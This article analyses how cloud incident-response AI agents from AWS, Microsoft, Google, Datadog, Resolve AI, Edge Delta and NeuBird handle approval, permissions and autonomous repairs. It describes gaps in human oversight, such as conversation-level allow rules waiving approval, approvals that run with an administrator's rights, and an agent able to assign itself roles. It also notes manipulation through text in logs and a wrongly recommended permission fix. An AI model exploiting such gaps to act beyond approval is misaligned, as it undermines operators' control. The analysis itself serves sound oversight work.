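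AWS also does not let the agent change permissions boundaries, which set an upper limit on what a role can do, whatever its other policies allow. These limits constrain the agent itself. If it could change them, an agent that ran into a limit could propose lifting it as part of a repair, and a hurried operator might agree.

The last group consists of operations that pass a role to a service. In AWS, a new server or function can have its own role, which gives the software on it certain permissions. AWS is concerned that passing a role could indirectly expand what the agent can do. For example, if an agent whose own role doesn't let it read customer records could start a server with a role that does, a program on that server could read the records for the agent.

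If an operator asks for one of these operations, the agent declines, explains why and, where it can, describes how to do it by hand. The table shows where several requests would stop if a customer used AWS's ready-made role.

| Requested change | Does the ready-made role allow it? | Result if the operator approves |
|---|---|---|
| Add a network route | Yes | It runs, as in Takayama's test |
| Add a security-group rule | Yes | Blocked in August 2026 because AWS did not support it |
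| Delete a database table | Yes | The agent refuses |
| Change a permissions boundary | No | The agent refuses, and the role would not allow it anyway |
| Start a server that carries a role | Only the server, without the role | The agent refuses, and the role would not allow it anyway |
| Edit an application's access policy | No | It fails because the role does not allow it |

The built-in rules on permissions boundaries and passed roles therefore matter mainly to customers who write their own, broader role. The deletion rules matter to every customer, because the ready-made role does not protect against deletion.

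These refusals prevent the agent from completing even a routine repair such as replacing a failed server, because the new server usually needs to carry the same role. They also do not cover every irreversible change. For example, shortening how long a system keeps its logs deletes no resource in AWS's sense, but it erases the older logs. Only the list of supported actions, the customer's role or an attentive operator can prevent a change like that.

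### Plans in stages, and whether anything runs without approval

Since July 2026 the agent has shown its proposed repairs inside the investigation, where an operator can refine them. The December release also lets operators run a mitigation plan stage by stage in a chat window, do some of the steps by hand, stop partway and roll back changes. An operator can use the manual steps to complete a plan like the one in Takayama's first test, where the agent could not perform the repair.

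AWS says the current agent proposes the exact operation, the resource it will change and the steps for reversing it. The agent checks that the action is safe, runs it and confirms that the problem is gone. A hypothetical plan for the slow web shop might have two stages. The first returns the checkout service to its previous version and checks page speed and completed orders. The second restores a connection limit that someone had raised as a stopgap. If pages are still slow after the first stage, the diagnosis was probably wrong, and the operator can stop before making a second unnecessary change.

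Writing the reversal steps in advance lets the operator judge them before approving the change. Those steps can still do damage if other people have used the system between the change and the reversal, as in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment.

As of early December 2026, AWS still requires approval before any directed action. It tells customers that "nothing runs until you approve", and the setting that turns the feature on carries a similar notice about every change. Customers can choose which actions the agent may propose in each account and with each tool, but this does not approve those actions in advance. On IBM's 2003 scale, the product is still at the predictive level, where software recommends actions and staff approve them.

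AWS promises approval before anything runs, and separately describes running plans one stage at a time, but these descriptions don't make clear whether a stage with three changes needs one approval or three. If one approval covers all three, the operator reviews them together, and a mistake in the third change is easier to miss.

The agent does many other things without asking for approval. It reads telemetry, posts findings in chat channels and stores what it has learned from earlier incidents. It can write and run code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but that code can make only read-only calls to AWS services. Customers can also build custom agents that run on a schedule, for instance to report slow database queries each morning. These activities use computing time and can mislead people, but they don't alter the running application.

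Ops Agent can also lead to changes indirectly. In a post on automated repair, AWS describes connecting it to the command-line version of Kiro, AWS's coding agent, to turn findings into deployed fixes without manual work. The approval requirement for Ops Agent's own actions does not automatically extend to other programs that act on its findings, so whether a person approves the fix depends on Kiro's permissions and the customer's rules for releasing code.

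### Automatic Reviews check the diagnosis

AWS has also begun to automate some of the checking after an investigation. On 9 October 2026 it introduced Reviews, which assess a completed investigation as helpful or not helpful and break the assessment down by criterion. At first an operator had to start each review. On 16 November AWS added Automatic Reviews, which check a sample of investigations.

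Customers set the sampling rate. On 22 November AWS changed the permitted range to a whole number from 1 to 10 while the feature is in preview, and said that higher rates would be available at general release. The *Document history* gives no unit, but a percentage is the most natural reading. If that is right, a company with five investigations a month would get an automatic Review every two months on average at the highest setting and every 20 months at the lowest. Large customers with hundreds of investigations would learn much more from these checks.

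A Review assesses the quality of the investigation, while an outcome audit would assess what a change did to the system. The results can differ because a correct diagnosis can lead to a harmful repair, and a restart can happen to end an incident that nobody has understood. A company can audit repairs afterwards using the agent's check of whether each action solved the problem, a dashboard that lists the actions, and CloudTrail, AWS's log of operations in an account, which links each action to the operator who approved it. For now, the company also has to approve repairs beforehand.

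Other features help operators find out where the agent goes wrong. With replay, also new in November, they can rerun an old investigation and compare the results. Since September, the agent has turned an operator's corrections of a failed investigation into lessons for the next time the same alarm goes off. Over time, a team could build up a record of how well the agent handles that team's kinds of incidents, which would be more informative than an average across all AWS customers.

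### Where the speed and accuracy figures come from

In its post on Kiro, AWS says that customers and partners reported up to 75% shorter resolution times, 80% faster investigations and 94% root-cause accuracy during the preview. The 75% is a best case, and all three figures are users' own reports rather than results from a randomized trial comparing similar incidents handled with and without the agent.

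Two customer accounts published by AWS show how such a figure can arise. Western Governors University, an online university in the United States, used the agent during a service disruption and resolved it in 28 minutes. Its staff estimated that this would otherwise have taken two hours, a 77% reduction. The agent traced the cause to the configuration of a single function and found internal documentation that nobody had known about. At the price Schmidt reports, $0.0083 per second of the agent's working time, 28 minutes costs about $14.

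Zenchef, a restaurant software company, had a fault during a hackathon, when its engineers were busy and its monitoring showed nothing significant. The agent ruled out an authentication problem and traced the fault to a new version of the code that could not handle one of the values in the database. This took 20 to 30 minutes, and Zenchef estimated that the same work would have taken one to two hours by hand. AWS puts the time saved at roughly 75%, but based on those ranges, it could be anywhere from 50% (30 minutes instead of 60) to 83% (20 instead of 120).

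Both comparisons rest on a guess about what would have happened without the agent, and companies are more likely to share successes than failures. Still, software that can search logs, code and deployments at the same time could plausibly save an hour on a problem like Zenchef's.

The savings figures come from the preview, which ended in March 2026, five months before the agent could change anything in an AWS account. The savings therefore came from faster diagnosis, while people still carried out the repairs. If the agent cuts an incident from two hours to thirty minutes, and five of those thirty minutes are spent waiting for approval, dropping the approval step would save five more minutes on top of the ninety already saved. The wait would be longer at night, when the operator first has to wake up, and the argument for dropping the approval step would be stronger.

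Approval lets people catch an agent's mistakes before it acts on them. At 94% accuracy, a company with 60 serious incidents a year would get three or four wrong root causes. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent does next. An unnecessary restart may interrupt service for a few seconds, while a wrong change to a network or a permission can start a second incident. It also depends on what counts as accurate, since an agent can identify the right components and deployment and still blame the wrong one.

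### A correct permission and a wrong table name

Schmidt's tests in April 2026 produced an error of this kind. For the tests, Schmidt used Terraform, a common infrastructure-as-code tool, to create small programs on Lambda, AWS's service for running code on demand.

The first program failed every time it ran, and the agent correctly identified it as the source of the errors. The second processed orders but lacked permission to write to its database table. The agent found the missing permission and the deployment that had left it out, and it used AWS's logs to reconstruct when each event happened, to the second.

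In the third test, a program for updating stock levels had the wrong table name in its settings. It tried to write to devops-agent-inventory-v1, but the real table was called devops-agent-inventory. AWS denied every request because the program's permission correctly covered the real table and not the one in its settings.

The agent found that the two names did not match and traced the mismatch to the right deployment. It also reported that the "-v1" table did not exist, but still concluded that the permission was wrong and should refer to that table. With that change, AWS would have stopped denying the requests, but they would still have failed because the table was missing. If the new permission had replaced the old one, correcting the table name afterwards would have brought back the original error. The actual fix was a one-line change to the Terraform files.

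Three tests on a small demonstration system can't establish an error rate, and AWS has changed the agent a good deal since April. The error is still instructive because the agent had all the evidence it needed. The proposed change alone would have looked like a plausible correction to a mismatched name, but an operator who read the full findings could have asked why a program should get permission to use a table that does not exist. The AWS Fundamentals newsletter *AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it* advises readers not to follow the agent's recommendations blindly.

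In April the agent could only recommend this change. It still could not make the change with the ready-made role that AWS introduced in the summer, because that role excludes changes to access policies. The role does allow changes to server settings and network routes, so the next chance to catch a similar mistake there would be the check that follows each action. In Schmidt's example, such a check should have found the program still failing, with a "not found" error instead of "access denied".

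## Azure SRE Agent: a choice between review and autonomous modes

AWS requires a person to approve every change its agent makes, but Microsoft lets customers turn off approval for Azure SRE Agent. The agent investigates incidents and runs scheduled tasks on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent*, it can manage every Azure service through the command-line tool and programming interfaces that operators already use. It proposes a change and waits for approval in Review mode, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports afterwards.

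### From preview to general availability

During the 2025 preview, Microsoft promised in *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)* that any action the agent took on a customer's behalf would need the customer's approval. But the same page offered an Autonomous mode, in which the agent could act without approval. The promise therefore held only for customers who chose Review mode, as the setup instructions told them to.

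Microsoft opened the preview to everyone, without sign-up, on 1 October 2025 (Jain, 2025). The agent became generally available on 10 March 2026, and *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) included usage figures from Microsoft's own services. From then on, any customer could run the agent in review or autonomous mode.

### An alert at 3:47 AM

The mode determines whether the agent asks before acting, while the agent's permissions limit which resources it can reach. The agent has its own account, called a managed identity, which can only read at first. To let it make changes, the customer assigns roles to that identity. A role can cover one resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, and Microsoft recommends subscription-wide roles only for development and testing.

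Microsoft's *Run modes* sets out what happens when the agent wants to change something:

| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has permission | It asks for consent, then acts | It acts |
| The agent lacks permission | It asks for consent, then for temporary access | It asks for temporary access |

The example in Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* begins at 3:47 AM, when the alerting service PagerDuty reports high memory use on prod-api, a web service in production. The agent acknowledges the alert and finds that memory use has been climbing since 1:30 and has reached 94%, though nobody has recently deployed a new version. Its stored notes show that a restart fixed a similar problem on 15 January, so it proposes another restart and posts its evidence in the incident thread.

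In Review mode, the agent then waits for someone to press Approve or Deny, while in Autonomous mode it restarts the service immediately. After a restart in either mode, it checks the result, finds memory use down to 42% and marks the incident as resolved.

Review mode needs someone awake to press Approve, although Microsoft introduces it as the agent handling everything "while you sleep". Acknowledging an alert also normally stops PagerDuty from escalating it to more people. A team that uses Review mode at night must therefore ensure that the approval request itself wakes someone, or prod-api may run out of memory while the agent waits.

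Autonomous mode doesn't help if the agent still has only its initial read access. It can't restart anything without requesting temporary access, so an operator still has to get up to approve the request.

An administrator grants that access by pressing a "Grant permissions" button, and the agent runs the command again with the administrator's credentials. For that command, the agent can exceed its own role, up to the limit of the administrator's rights, whereas approval on AWS narrows the agent's permissions to a single operation. A narrow role on Azure therefore restricts the agent less than it appears to if the people who approve its requests have broad rights.

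The restart is a reasonable mitigation, but memory that climbs for hours without a new release, and has done so before, suggests a slow leak. A restart frees the memory without fixing the leak. An operator who approved the restart at least knows that it happened, whereas in Autonomous mode someone has to find it in the log, where Microsoft records each Azure command, the identity that ran it, the diagnosis behind it and the result. If nobody reads the log, the agent could keep restarting prod-api every few weeks.

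### Who may approve

Only an SRE Agent Administrator can approve actions. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes three lesser roles. A Reader can look at incidents, a Standard User can also chat with the agent and request actions, and an Author can write response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a certain kind of alert. Whoever creates the agent becomes an Administrator automatically.

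Microsoft suggests the Standard User role for first responders and the Administrator role for managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders. A first responder at 3:47 AM could then read the proposed restart but would have to wake someone else to approve it.

The split resembles segregation of duties, in which an engineer requests a change and a manager approves it, but it is less strict because an Administrator can do both. Although Authors can't approve even a single restart, they set the mode in the response plans they write, so they can apparently decide in advance that a whole class of alerts needs no approval.

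At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft moved approvals into the chat where a team discusses an incident. Microsoft's *Beyond the pilot* (2026) announces a public preview for Microsoft Teams and a private one for Slack, and illustrates the feature with an invented incident. At 2:07 AM, a shop's checkout slows down. The checkout team's agent traces the delay to a gateway that belongs to the networking team, and asks that team's agent to investigate. The second agent finds a recent configuration change and recommends a rollback. A networking engineer joins the chat and asks for the rollback. Because the rollback affects production, the agent pauses for approval, which the same engineer gives. Service is back to normal at 2:21.

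The approval in this story adds very little delay or independent scrutiny, since the engineer is already in the chat and has just asked for the change. It mainly shows the engineer the exact action before it runs. The separation between the two agents protects the system more, because the checkout agent has no access to the gateway and could not have changed it in any mode.

At Ignite, Microsoft also introduced connectors that let the agent investigate systems on AWS and Google Cloud, subject to the same modes and to each cloud's permissions. It announced a small, temporary version of the agent in the web portal for Azure Container Apps, a service for running packaged programs. That version never changes anything and asks for approval even before it reads data.

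### Emails, messages and outside queries

In Review mode, the agent needs approval only for Azure infrastructure operations, such as Azure and Kubernetes commands that make changes. It can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval, guided by its own reasoning and the customer's response plan.

That boundary does not match the risk very closely. A restart interrupts a service for perhaps a minute, but nobody can take back internal details emailed to the wrong person.

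Customers can close the gap with two further controls, which Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* explains. A policy is a list of rules that allow a tool, deny it or require the agent to ask. A hook is a check, either a script or a second language model, that examines each request in context and takes precedence over the policies. Together with the modes, they produce these results:

| What applies to the request | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
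|---|---|---|
| A hook that returns "ask" | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |
| A deny rule | Blocked | Blocked |
| An allow rule | Runs | Runs |
| An ask rule | Waits for approval | Runs |
| No rule, and the request changes Azure infrastructure | Waits for approval | Runs |
| No rule, and the request sends an email | Runs | Runs |

An ask rule does not make the agent wait for a person in Autonomous mode, because the system approves the request automatically. A customer who wants most changes to run without human approval but a few to wait for it needs a hook for those few.

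Allow rules also weaken Review mode. Any user can add one for a single conversation, and the agent then uses the allowed tool without asking, unless an administrator has denied that tool for the whole agent. Microsoft presents this as a temporary override for on-call engineers, but it also lets someone who isn't permitted to approve a restart waive approval for every restart in that conversation. Administrators who rely on Review mode to stop certain commands would do better to deny them outright.

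### Defaults that differ from the advice

Each response plan and each scheduled task has its own mode, and there is also a setting for the agent as a whole. Microsoft changed how these fit together soon after the release:

| | March 2026 | June 2026 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Default for the whole agent | Review | Review |
| Effect of that setting | Upper limit for every plan and task | Applies only where a plan or task has no mode of its own |
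| Default for a response plan | Review | Autonomous |
| Default for a scheduled task | Autonomous | Autonomous |

In March, a new customer's agent could not act alone until someone raised the upper limit. By mid-June Microsoft had removed that limit and made Autonomous the default for response plans. Microsoft's *Run Modes* still listed the same defaults in late October.

The settings page can now show Review for the agent as a whole while a response plan is set to make changes without asking. At first, the agent's read-only access prevents those changes. But if someone later grants write access so that the agent can carry out approved repairs, any plan left at its default can also make changes without approval.

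Microsoft's advice is more cautious than its defaults. The company recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. It advises customers to start with Review, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the patterns they always approve to Autonomous. To follow this advice, a customer has to change the default on every response plan for a production system.

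Whether two to four weeks is long enough depends on how often the alert fires. If a proposal is wrong with probability p, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of seeing n good proposals in a row is

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)^n

An agent that is wrong one time in ten has a 35% chance of getting ten cases in a row right. If an alert fires every day, the same agent has about a 5% chance of getting all 28 cases right over four weeks. A company with only a handful of serious incidents a month would see most patterns once or not at all. Even Narya, which had many similar servers to compare, often needed more than a month.

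A record of approvals also doesn't show that the repairs worked, as the change boards of British financial firms illustrate. A team deciding whether to switch to autonomous mode should therefore use the agent's log to count how many approved changes worked.

Another problem is that switching a trigger to Autonomous authorises the agent's response to an alert rather than a particular repair. Microsoft advertises that the same symptom may lead to a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, depending on the evidence. A team might approve ten restarts of prod-api, switch the trigger, and find that the agent responds to the eleventh alert with a change nobody has seen it make.

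The policies offer a narrower standing approval. The team could keep the response plan in Review and add an allow rule that matches only the command for restarting prod-api. The agent would then restart that service at 3:47 AM without waking anyone, but would still have to ask before doing anything else to Azure. The team would need a hook to add conditions such as "at most once a day", because the rule checks only the tool and the text of the command.

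### What the agent cannot do in either mode

Microsoft's agent can run any Azure command that its permissions allow, except for a few that Microsoft blocks, while AWS limits its agent to a list of supported operations. With the right role, Microsoft's agent could, for example, add the kind of firewall rule that AWS's agent refused to add in Takayama's test.

The agent never runs Azure commands that delete or remove something, and refers the operator to the Azure portal instead. It also never runs commands for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys, because the output could expose credentials. Before it changes a resource, it checks for a management lock, a marker operators use to protect the resource. If it finds a read-only lock, it does not change the resource, whatever its mode or permissions.

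Locks are the most useful of these limits for a cautious customer, since an operator can lock an orders database without having to predict which command might damage it. The ban on deletion is less complete because, as with AWS's agent, it does not stop commands that destroy data indirectly, such as those that shorten log retention. Microsoft's sample policy also explicitly denies deletions in Kubernetes, which suggests that the built-in ban may not cover every tool.

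Microsoft allows the agent to change access rights. Its examples of permitted write commands include `az role assignment create`, which gives a person or program a role, alongside commands for restarting a web service and resizing a server. An Administrator has to approve such a command in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode the agent can run it without asking if its identity has the right to assign roles. Azure's common Contributor role lacks that right, but the Owner role has it. AWS's ready-made role, by contrast, excludes such changes.

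A mistaken role assignment is more serious than a mistaken restart because the restart is over within a minute or so, while the new access lasts until someone notices it. The agent could also give itself more permissions. A customer using Autonomous mode can prevent such assignments by not giving the agent the right to assign roles, or by adding a deny rule for the command.

### Microsoft's figures from its own services

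When Azure SRE Agent became generally available, Jain reported that Microsoft had deployed more than 1,300 agents on its own services, and that they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents and saved over 20,000 engineering hours "every month".

The 20,000 hours were probably a total rather than a monthly figure. Four months earlier, *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025), another post for Microsoft, gave 20,000 hours as the total saved so far. In April 2026, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) put the savings over nine months at more than 50,000 hours. At 20,000 hours a month, they would have come to 180,000. The average was closer to 5,600 hours a month, or about an hour and a half for each of the 35,000 incidents.

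The incident count is also hard to interpret. Jain described the 35,000 incidents as mitigated, and AbdulAziz described them as handled autonomously. But AbdulAziz also wrote that everything happens within "human approval checks" and that some teams use the agent only to help with investigations. The count may therefore include incidents that the agent only helped investigate, or that it repaired after a person approved the action.

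AbdulAziz gives more detail for two teams. Engineers on Azure Container Apps responded positively to 89% of the agent's root-cause analyses, which measures their satisfaction rather than the agent's accuracy. The Azure App Service team cut its average time to mitigation from 40.5 hours to 3 minutes. It is hard to believe that this 800-fold improvement compares similar incidents. The earlier average probably includes many minor problems that waited until someone had time for them, so removing the wait could account for much of the gain.

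By August 2026, the agent was in use across more than 3,000 internal services and had processed more than 1.5 million incidents, according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026). It resolved "up to 50%" of those incidents without human intervention. That figure may come from the best service or month, so the overall share could be much lower.

Four days before that announcement, an engineering manager at Microsoft wrote in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) that the company required human approval for every change in production and blocked deletions while it developed a way to let low-risk changes through. If that rule applied to all the internal services, the incidents resolved without people cannot have involved a change to a production system. They may have been false alarms, duplicates or routine requests. Alternatively,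 some teams may have had looser rules.

Microsoft has not published how many changes the agent made without approval, how many of its proposals people rejected, or how often a repair failed or made an incident worse. A customer deciding whether to leave a response plan on Autonomous would learn more from those numbers than from the hours saved. Microsoft could probably calculate at least the failure rate, since the agent logs the result of every change it makes.

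## Google Cloud, Datadog, Resolve AI, NeuBird and Edge Delta: who carries out the fix

AWS's and Microsoft's competitors handle approval differently, and some call an agent autonomous when investigating is the only thing it does by itself. To compare these products, a buyer needs to know what each agent can read, what it can change, who approves a change and what the maker plans to add. Google Cloud sells an agent for its own cloud, as AWS and Microsoft do. Datadog and Edge Delta sell monitoring software for systems on other companies' clouds, and Resolve AI and NeuBird are startups that sell operations agents.

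| Product | Date of the evidence | What it can change | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Cloud Assist | August–September 2026 | Cloud resources | The user who asked for the change |
| Resolve AI | April 2026 | Alerts, which it can mute, and code | A person, every time |
| Datadog's Bits AI | November 2026 | Kubernetes workloads; AWS resources in preview | A person, or a rule the customer wrote in advance |
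| Edge Delta | August 2026 | Depends on the level the customer sets | A person at the lower levels, nobody at the highest |
| NeuBird's Incident Command | December 2026, an interview | Software patches, according to its president | The customer's "approvals and gates" |

### Google's agent makes changes only when a user asks

Gemini Cloud Assist works with two sets of permissions. According to Google Cloud, when a user types a request in the chat panel, the agent can see and change whatever that user can, but it needs the user's explicit consent for each change. When it works in the background, for instance after an alert, it uses its own identity, which by default can read only telemetry and logs. It can't open databases or storage unless an administrator grants access.

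An investigation by Google Cloud's agent produces one or more hypotheses with suggested next steps. For some faults, the user can press "Generate plan" to have the agent write out a repair with the exact commands. The user reads the plan, and the agent carries it out only after the user presses "Run". Google Cloud describes one "Run" button for the actions in a plan, so a plan with five commands may need only one approval.

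AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. In Google's chat panel, the agent can do whatever the user is allowed to do, so an agent working for the owner of an account could in principle change almost anything in it. The user therefore has more kinds of mistakes to catch before consenting than on AWS. Google's audit log also records the agent's changes under the user's name. This makes it clear who is responsible, but a company that wants to count how often the agent's repairs went wrong may struggle to tell the agent's changes from the user's own.

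The background agents entered private preview on 22 April 2026 for customers with a Premium Support contract. Once an administrator switches them on, they look for the cause of an alert or a jump in costs and report what they find. Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes* specify that these investigations change nothing. *Gemini Cloud Assist* (Bachman and Envid, 2026), Google's announcement from the same day, describes the product more broadly, saying that it "proactively executes complex tasks" that used to need constant human oversight, namely designing applications, troubleshooting and cutting costs.

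Google has signalled that it wants to go further. *Supercharge your SRE team with Gemini Cloud Assist*, a session at its April conference, called autonomous agents the product's "next frontier", but the agents it described still only found causes and wrote repair plans. In September Google still promised on the product page that the assistant acts only with explicit user authorisation, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist* listed the whole product as a free preview.

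Google is making what may be a more significant change by opening its agent to other AI programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. A coding assistant on a developer's laptop can then ask Gemini Cloud Assist to investigate a fault. *Gemini Cloud Assist*, the guide to this connection, says the assistant can also have it create, update or delete cloud resources if a setting called Agent Actions is on. AWS's and Microsoft's agents will not delete resources even with approval. The guide does not say whether Google's agent still asks a person before each change when the request comes from another program. The connection was in private preview in August, so few customers could be affected.

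### Resolve AI keeps the model away from the controls

Resolve AI's agent could change far less in the spring of 2026. Resolve AI's *Mitigation Actions*, as it stood on 29 April, lists one supported type of action, muting an alert for a set time in one of five monitoring tools. It also gives reverting a suspect code change as an example of what the agent might propose. The agent proposes code changes as pull requests, which developers review before adopting, and a person must approve even opening a request.

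The language model writes a proposal, such as muting an alert for 60 minutes, and gives its reasons. Someone then clicks Approve or Reject in Resolve AI's interface or in Slack. A separate program, the execution engine, makes the change only after approval. The model has no access to commands that change anything, so if it makes an error, or if an outsider manipulates it through text in a log, the worst it can do is make a bad proposal. Bindschaedler's design has a similar separation.

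Each proposal shows a risk level. Resolve AI rates muting an alert as low risk because a user can revoke the mute at any time and the alert comes back immediately. That rating reflects how easy the action is to reverse, but harm can occur before anyone reverses it. Suppose the web shop's operator mutes the alert for slow pages after the rollback because it keeps firing while the backlog of orders clears. If a second fault slows the checkout half an hour later, the muted alert won't notify anyone, and the shop can lose orders before someone revokes the mute.

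Proposals also expire, so if nobody responds to a one-hour mute suggested at 3 AM, an operator can't approve it by accident later that morning. Resolve AI says both that muting is on for all organisations and that every action type starts out disabled, so a new customer would need to check the default settings. Either way, the agent can't mute anything until the customer replaces its read-only credentials with ones that allow changes.

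### Datadog's customers write the rules in advance

In March 2026, Datadog's incident agent, then called Bits AI SRE, could follow a diagnosis with a code fix suggested by a second agent, a feature Datadog's *Take Action* listed as a preview. By 9 June, the company was announcing agents that could run operations autonomously, as SiliconANGLE's *Datadog launches more than 100 features at DASH* (2026) reports. Datadog expanded the product again on 30 November. *Datadog gives Bits AI autonomy & adds control plane* (Lagonsin, 2026) quotes Datadog's technology chief as calling Bits AI "fully autonomous, with clear controls and guardrails".

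Three days before that launch, Datadog's *Bits Remediation* documentation listed three ways to repair infrastructure. The operator could copy a command and run it, click Approve and let the agent run it, or let the agent act without asking. The third option and all actions on AWS were in preview, and customers had to request access. Lagonsin reports that several other Datadog products became generally available at the launch but does not include autonomous repair among them, so "fully autonomous" may still apply only to customers in the preview.

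Datadog's agent reads the telemetry that customers already send to the company. To change anything itself, it needs a guardrail, a rule in which the customer specifies an action and the resources it may affect. If no guardrail covers a repair, the agent can't run it even with a person's approval. *Remediate issues autonomously with Bits Infrastructure Operations*, by Datadog product managers Hsiao, Kalish and Vaidyanathan, gives the example of a team that lets the agent adjust its checkout service's memory limits in staging, a copy of the system for testing, but requires approval for the same adjustment in production.

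This is standing approval for a given action, service and environment. It is narrower than setting an alert to Autonomous in Azure, which lets the agent choose the repair. A team could use it to come close to the web shop rule, under which the agent may roll back the checkout service but must ask before doing anything else. However, Hsiao and colleagues do not mention limits on how often an action may run, and without such a limit the agent could roll back the same service repeatedly.

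Guardrails also depend on the customer's own labels and code. If someone mislabels a production server as staging, the agent will treat it as staging. The available actions include restarting a server and running a program on AWS's Lambda service. A restart does roughly the same thing every time, but a Lambda program does whatever its author wrote, which could be clearing a cache or emptying a database table. A customer who allows that action needs to know what every program the rule covers does.

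For changes that need approval, Datadog's documentation shows the agent proposing the same patch for four production clusters, with a separate Approve button for each. An operator can patch one cluster and see whether it recovers before patching the next, which limits the damage a bad patch can do, as a staged release does. Google's single "Run" button doesn't allow such a pause unless the user asks for a smaller plan.

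A repair to the running system may also need a matching change to the infrastructure-as-code files. If the agent raises a memory limit but the files still contain the old value, the next deployment will restore that value and the fault will return. The agent can therefore open a pull request that updates the files. Developers can review it at their own pace because the emergency repair is already in effect.

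When the agent acts without approval, it records the action, the guardrail that allowed it and the investigation behind it. It notifies a Slack channel only if the customer has set one up for that guardrail. The documented way to check whether a repair worked is to press a "Verify Resolution" button. The result may be "Not resolved yet" for a while because the measurements still include old errors. A team that relies on autonomous repairs therefore has to decide who presses the button and when.

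Datadog also reports that an average investigation now costs a tenth of what it did when the product launched. According to EconoTimes' *Datadog Expands Bits AI, Adds AI Control Plane as Shares Rise 3.22%* (2026), the company expects the lower cost to let the agent examine more alerts and start earlier. More investigations will probably lead to more proposed repairs, and a team that could easily approve five a month may not keep up with five a day. For agents that investigate every small alert, the number of decisions could become a reason to drop approval, as it was for Google's Autopilot.

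### Edge Delta's five levels

Of these companies, Edge Delta has published the clearest scale of autonomy. *Introducing Guardrails* (Asan, 2026) describes five levels that closely match the degrees of human control.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 Observe | Reads | Everything else | Observation |
| L1 Recommend | Comments on code, monitors and settings | Makes every change | Proposal |
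| L2 Propose | Drafts the change itself | Accepts or rejects the draft | Proposal |
| L3 Act with approval | Carries out approved actions | Approves each action in a queue | Per-action approval |
| L4 Autonomous | Acts, then reports | Reviews the results | Outcome audit |

New accounts start at L2, where the agent writes code changes, monitors and dashboards, but none of them takes effect until somebody accepts it. The customer can therefore judge the agent's work before giving it authority to act. An administrator can return the whole account to L0 with one click. Microsoft's response plans, by comparison, start as Autonomous, although the agent's read-only access limits what they can do at first.

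Many teams release code changes automatically as soon as a developer accepts them. For these teams, accepting a draft at L2 changes the live system within minutes, much like approving an action at L3. The safety of L2 then depends on the team's tests and code review.

A customer can also set a different level for each of six areas of work: code, deployments and infrastructure, data pipelines, monitors and incidents, collaboration, and the agents themselves. For example, the agent might act with approval on monitors but only observe deployments. Edge Delta first planned to set levels for each connected tool, but customers objected that they think about how far to trust an agent with rollbacks, not with a particular product.

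The drawback is that each area is broad. Restarting a service and rebuilding a network could both count as deployments and infrastructure, so a customer who wants the first to run automatically would have to allow the second as well, unless the agent's credentials prevent it. A newly connected tool also takes on the level of its area. Asan presents this as a convenience, because customers don't have to revisit an old decision when they connect a new deployment tool, but it also means that L4 can end up covering actions nobody considered when choosing it. Datadog's guardrails take more work to write but allow much finer distinctions.

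Before a change of level takes effect, Edge Delta shows the administrator which capabilities would switch on or off in each area and how to reverse the change. The administrator can also export a signed report of everything the agents may do. On Azure, a team has to work out what the agent may do from its mode, response plans, policies and permissions.

Even at L0, the agent sends telemetry to a language model, and logs often contain passwords recorded by accident. Edge Delta replaces passwords, access keys and card numbers with placeholders before the model sees them. It keeps names and internet addresses because they help with diagnosis, so customers with strict privacy rules still have to consider what the agent reads.

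### When repeated approvals lead to autonomy

Edge Delta plans to let customers set different autonomy levels for test systems and production. It records every approval, rejection and change of level, and plans to use that record to recommend when an area should move to a higher level. Datadog's agent already makes such recommendations. After a team has approved the same kind of fix several times, the agent suggests a guardrail that would let the fix run automatically. When a fix runs this way, the team gets a low-priority entry with the cause and the repair, so it can audit the outcome later.

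This is a reasonable way to find candidates for standing approval, since a fix that people always approve is a lot like a standard change. But the approval rate depends on the approvers as well as the agent. Suppose an agent proposes 20 fixes and two are bad. A careful team rejects both and has a 90% approval rate, while a tired team approves all 20 and has a 100% rate. The tired team is then more likely to be advised to stop checking, even though its agent is no better.

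Counting successful repairs would be better, though not foolproof. In one of Datadog's examples, a program keeps crashing because its memory limit is too low, and the fix is to raise the limit. If the real cause is a memory leak, each increase will stop the crashes for a while and look like a success. An audit therefore has to examine the series of repairs as well as each one, so that someone notices when the limit has been raised repeatedly.

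Datadog's product chief, Yanbing Li, told Lagonsin's publication that agents are now limited by control and visibility, not capability. Datadog sells tools for both and launched several that day, so it has an interest in that diagnosis. Li is probably half right. Better controls would let more teams hand over routine fixes, but the agent in Schmidt's third test had all the evidence and still recommended the wrong repair, which is a failure of capability.

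### NeuBird and patching in seconds

NeuBird introduced Incident Command at re:Invent in early December 2026. The product puts NeuBird's agent in charge of responding to an outage, much like the lead agent in AWS's system, and the agent brings people in when it needs their judgement. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the agent combines other companies' language models with NeuBird's own "context engine", which runs inside the customer's environment and maps in real time how services depend on each other.

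NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, made the much stronger claim that its agent can pick up a newly published vulnerability, find or build a patch and help roll it out in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's policies and approvals. He said one of the world's largest technology companies, which he did not name, used to need a week for this.

The quoted speed is hard to reconcile with the approvals. A person needs more than a few seconds to read what a patch changes, so either the approvals are rules the customer set earlier, or the quoted time excludes the wait for someone to decide. Building and testing software usually takes minutes or more, and a careful rollout takes longer still because the company waits to see whether the first machines stay healthy. The quoted time may describe how fast the agent makes each decision, but it can't include human review and a staged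 release.

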